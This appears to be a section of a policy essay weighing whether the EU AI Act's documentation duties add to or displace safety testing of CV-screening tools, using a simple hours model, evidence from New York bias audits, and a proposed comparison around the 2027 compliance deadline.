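The argument that compliance work displaces safety work starts from engineers' limited time. The engineers who understand a system best often have to write its technical file. Their managers know that an authority can fine the company for a missing document but probably won't notice a weakness that nobody tested for, so effort shifts to what an auditor can check. Schnitzer and colleagues found that most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems concern processes or documentation. A file that shows no problems may also reassure people who would otherwise have kept looking for them.

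The argument that the Act makes systems safer is that companies have too little reason to run some tests without a legal duty. The people whom a ranking tool wrongly rejects are not the vendor's customers, and the employer who pays for the tool never learns how good they were, so competition gives the vendor little reason to spend money on finding them. An engineer who wants to test for these errors can use a legal duty to argue for a budget, and the duty stops competitors from undercutting the vendor by skipping the test. Documentation can also improve safety, because a vendor cannot honestly document a test of how the tool treats career breaks without running it.

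Simple arithmetic shows when each case holds. Suppose a team has a fixed number of hours, spends a share *f* of them on safety when left alone, and then has to spend *C* hours on compliance, of which a share *s* improves safety. The change in safety work is:

**change = C × (s − f)**

Take two teams with 1,000 hours each. Compliance takes 300 hours, and 20% of that is useful testing.

| | Safety hours before | Safety hours after |
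|---|---|---|
| Careless team (*f* = 5%) | 50 | 60 + 35 = 95 |
| Careful team (*f* = 30%) | 300 | 60 + 210 = 270 |

The same rule nearly doubles the careless team's safety work and cuts the careful team's by a tenth. The careful team can avoid this loss if the company hires someone to do the extra work. The model counts every safety hour as equally valuable, so it overstates the benefit of compliance if the required tests are poor.

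New York offers the best support for the idea that companies put their effort into what is audited. Nearly every audit there covered only the groups that the law names, and so left out disability and age. But nobody recorded how much other testing companies did before 2023, so it is unclear whether the audits displaced any of it. Companies may have done no other testing, in which case the law only added a narrow test.

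The practitioner studies slightly support the opposite view. People who spend a few hours a month on compliance and lack test data on subgroups don't seem to have an extensive safety programme to lose, so a duty to obtain such data would probably create new work for them. The German staff bypassed policies to save time, which suggests that some of this work will exist only on paper unless it fits into normal development. PIP's certificates show that *s* can be close to zero when a company is willing to deceive its assessor.

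The Act is therefore more likely to add safety work than to displace it at ordinary recruitment vendors, provided that authorities ask to see test results as well as procedures. Displacement is more plausible at companies that already test thoroughly. Neither judgement is based on a measurement of *s* or *f* in a company subject to the Act.

The Act's timetable will let researchers measure whether its requirements make CV-screening tools less likely to miss qualified people. Tools released shortly before 2 December 2027 will be exempt until their design changes significantly, while similar tools released shortly afterwards will have to comply. Researchers could run both kinds on the same CVs and compare how many qualified people each misses. The comparison would be imperfect because vendors choose when to release, and the less careful ones may hurry to beat the deadline. Testing successive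 versions from the same vendor would reduce that problem, but researchers would have to start collecting the older versions before the deadline.
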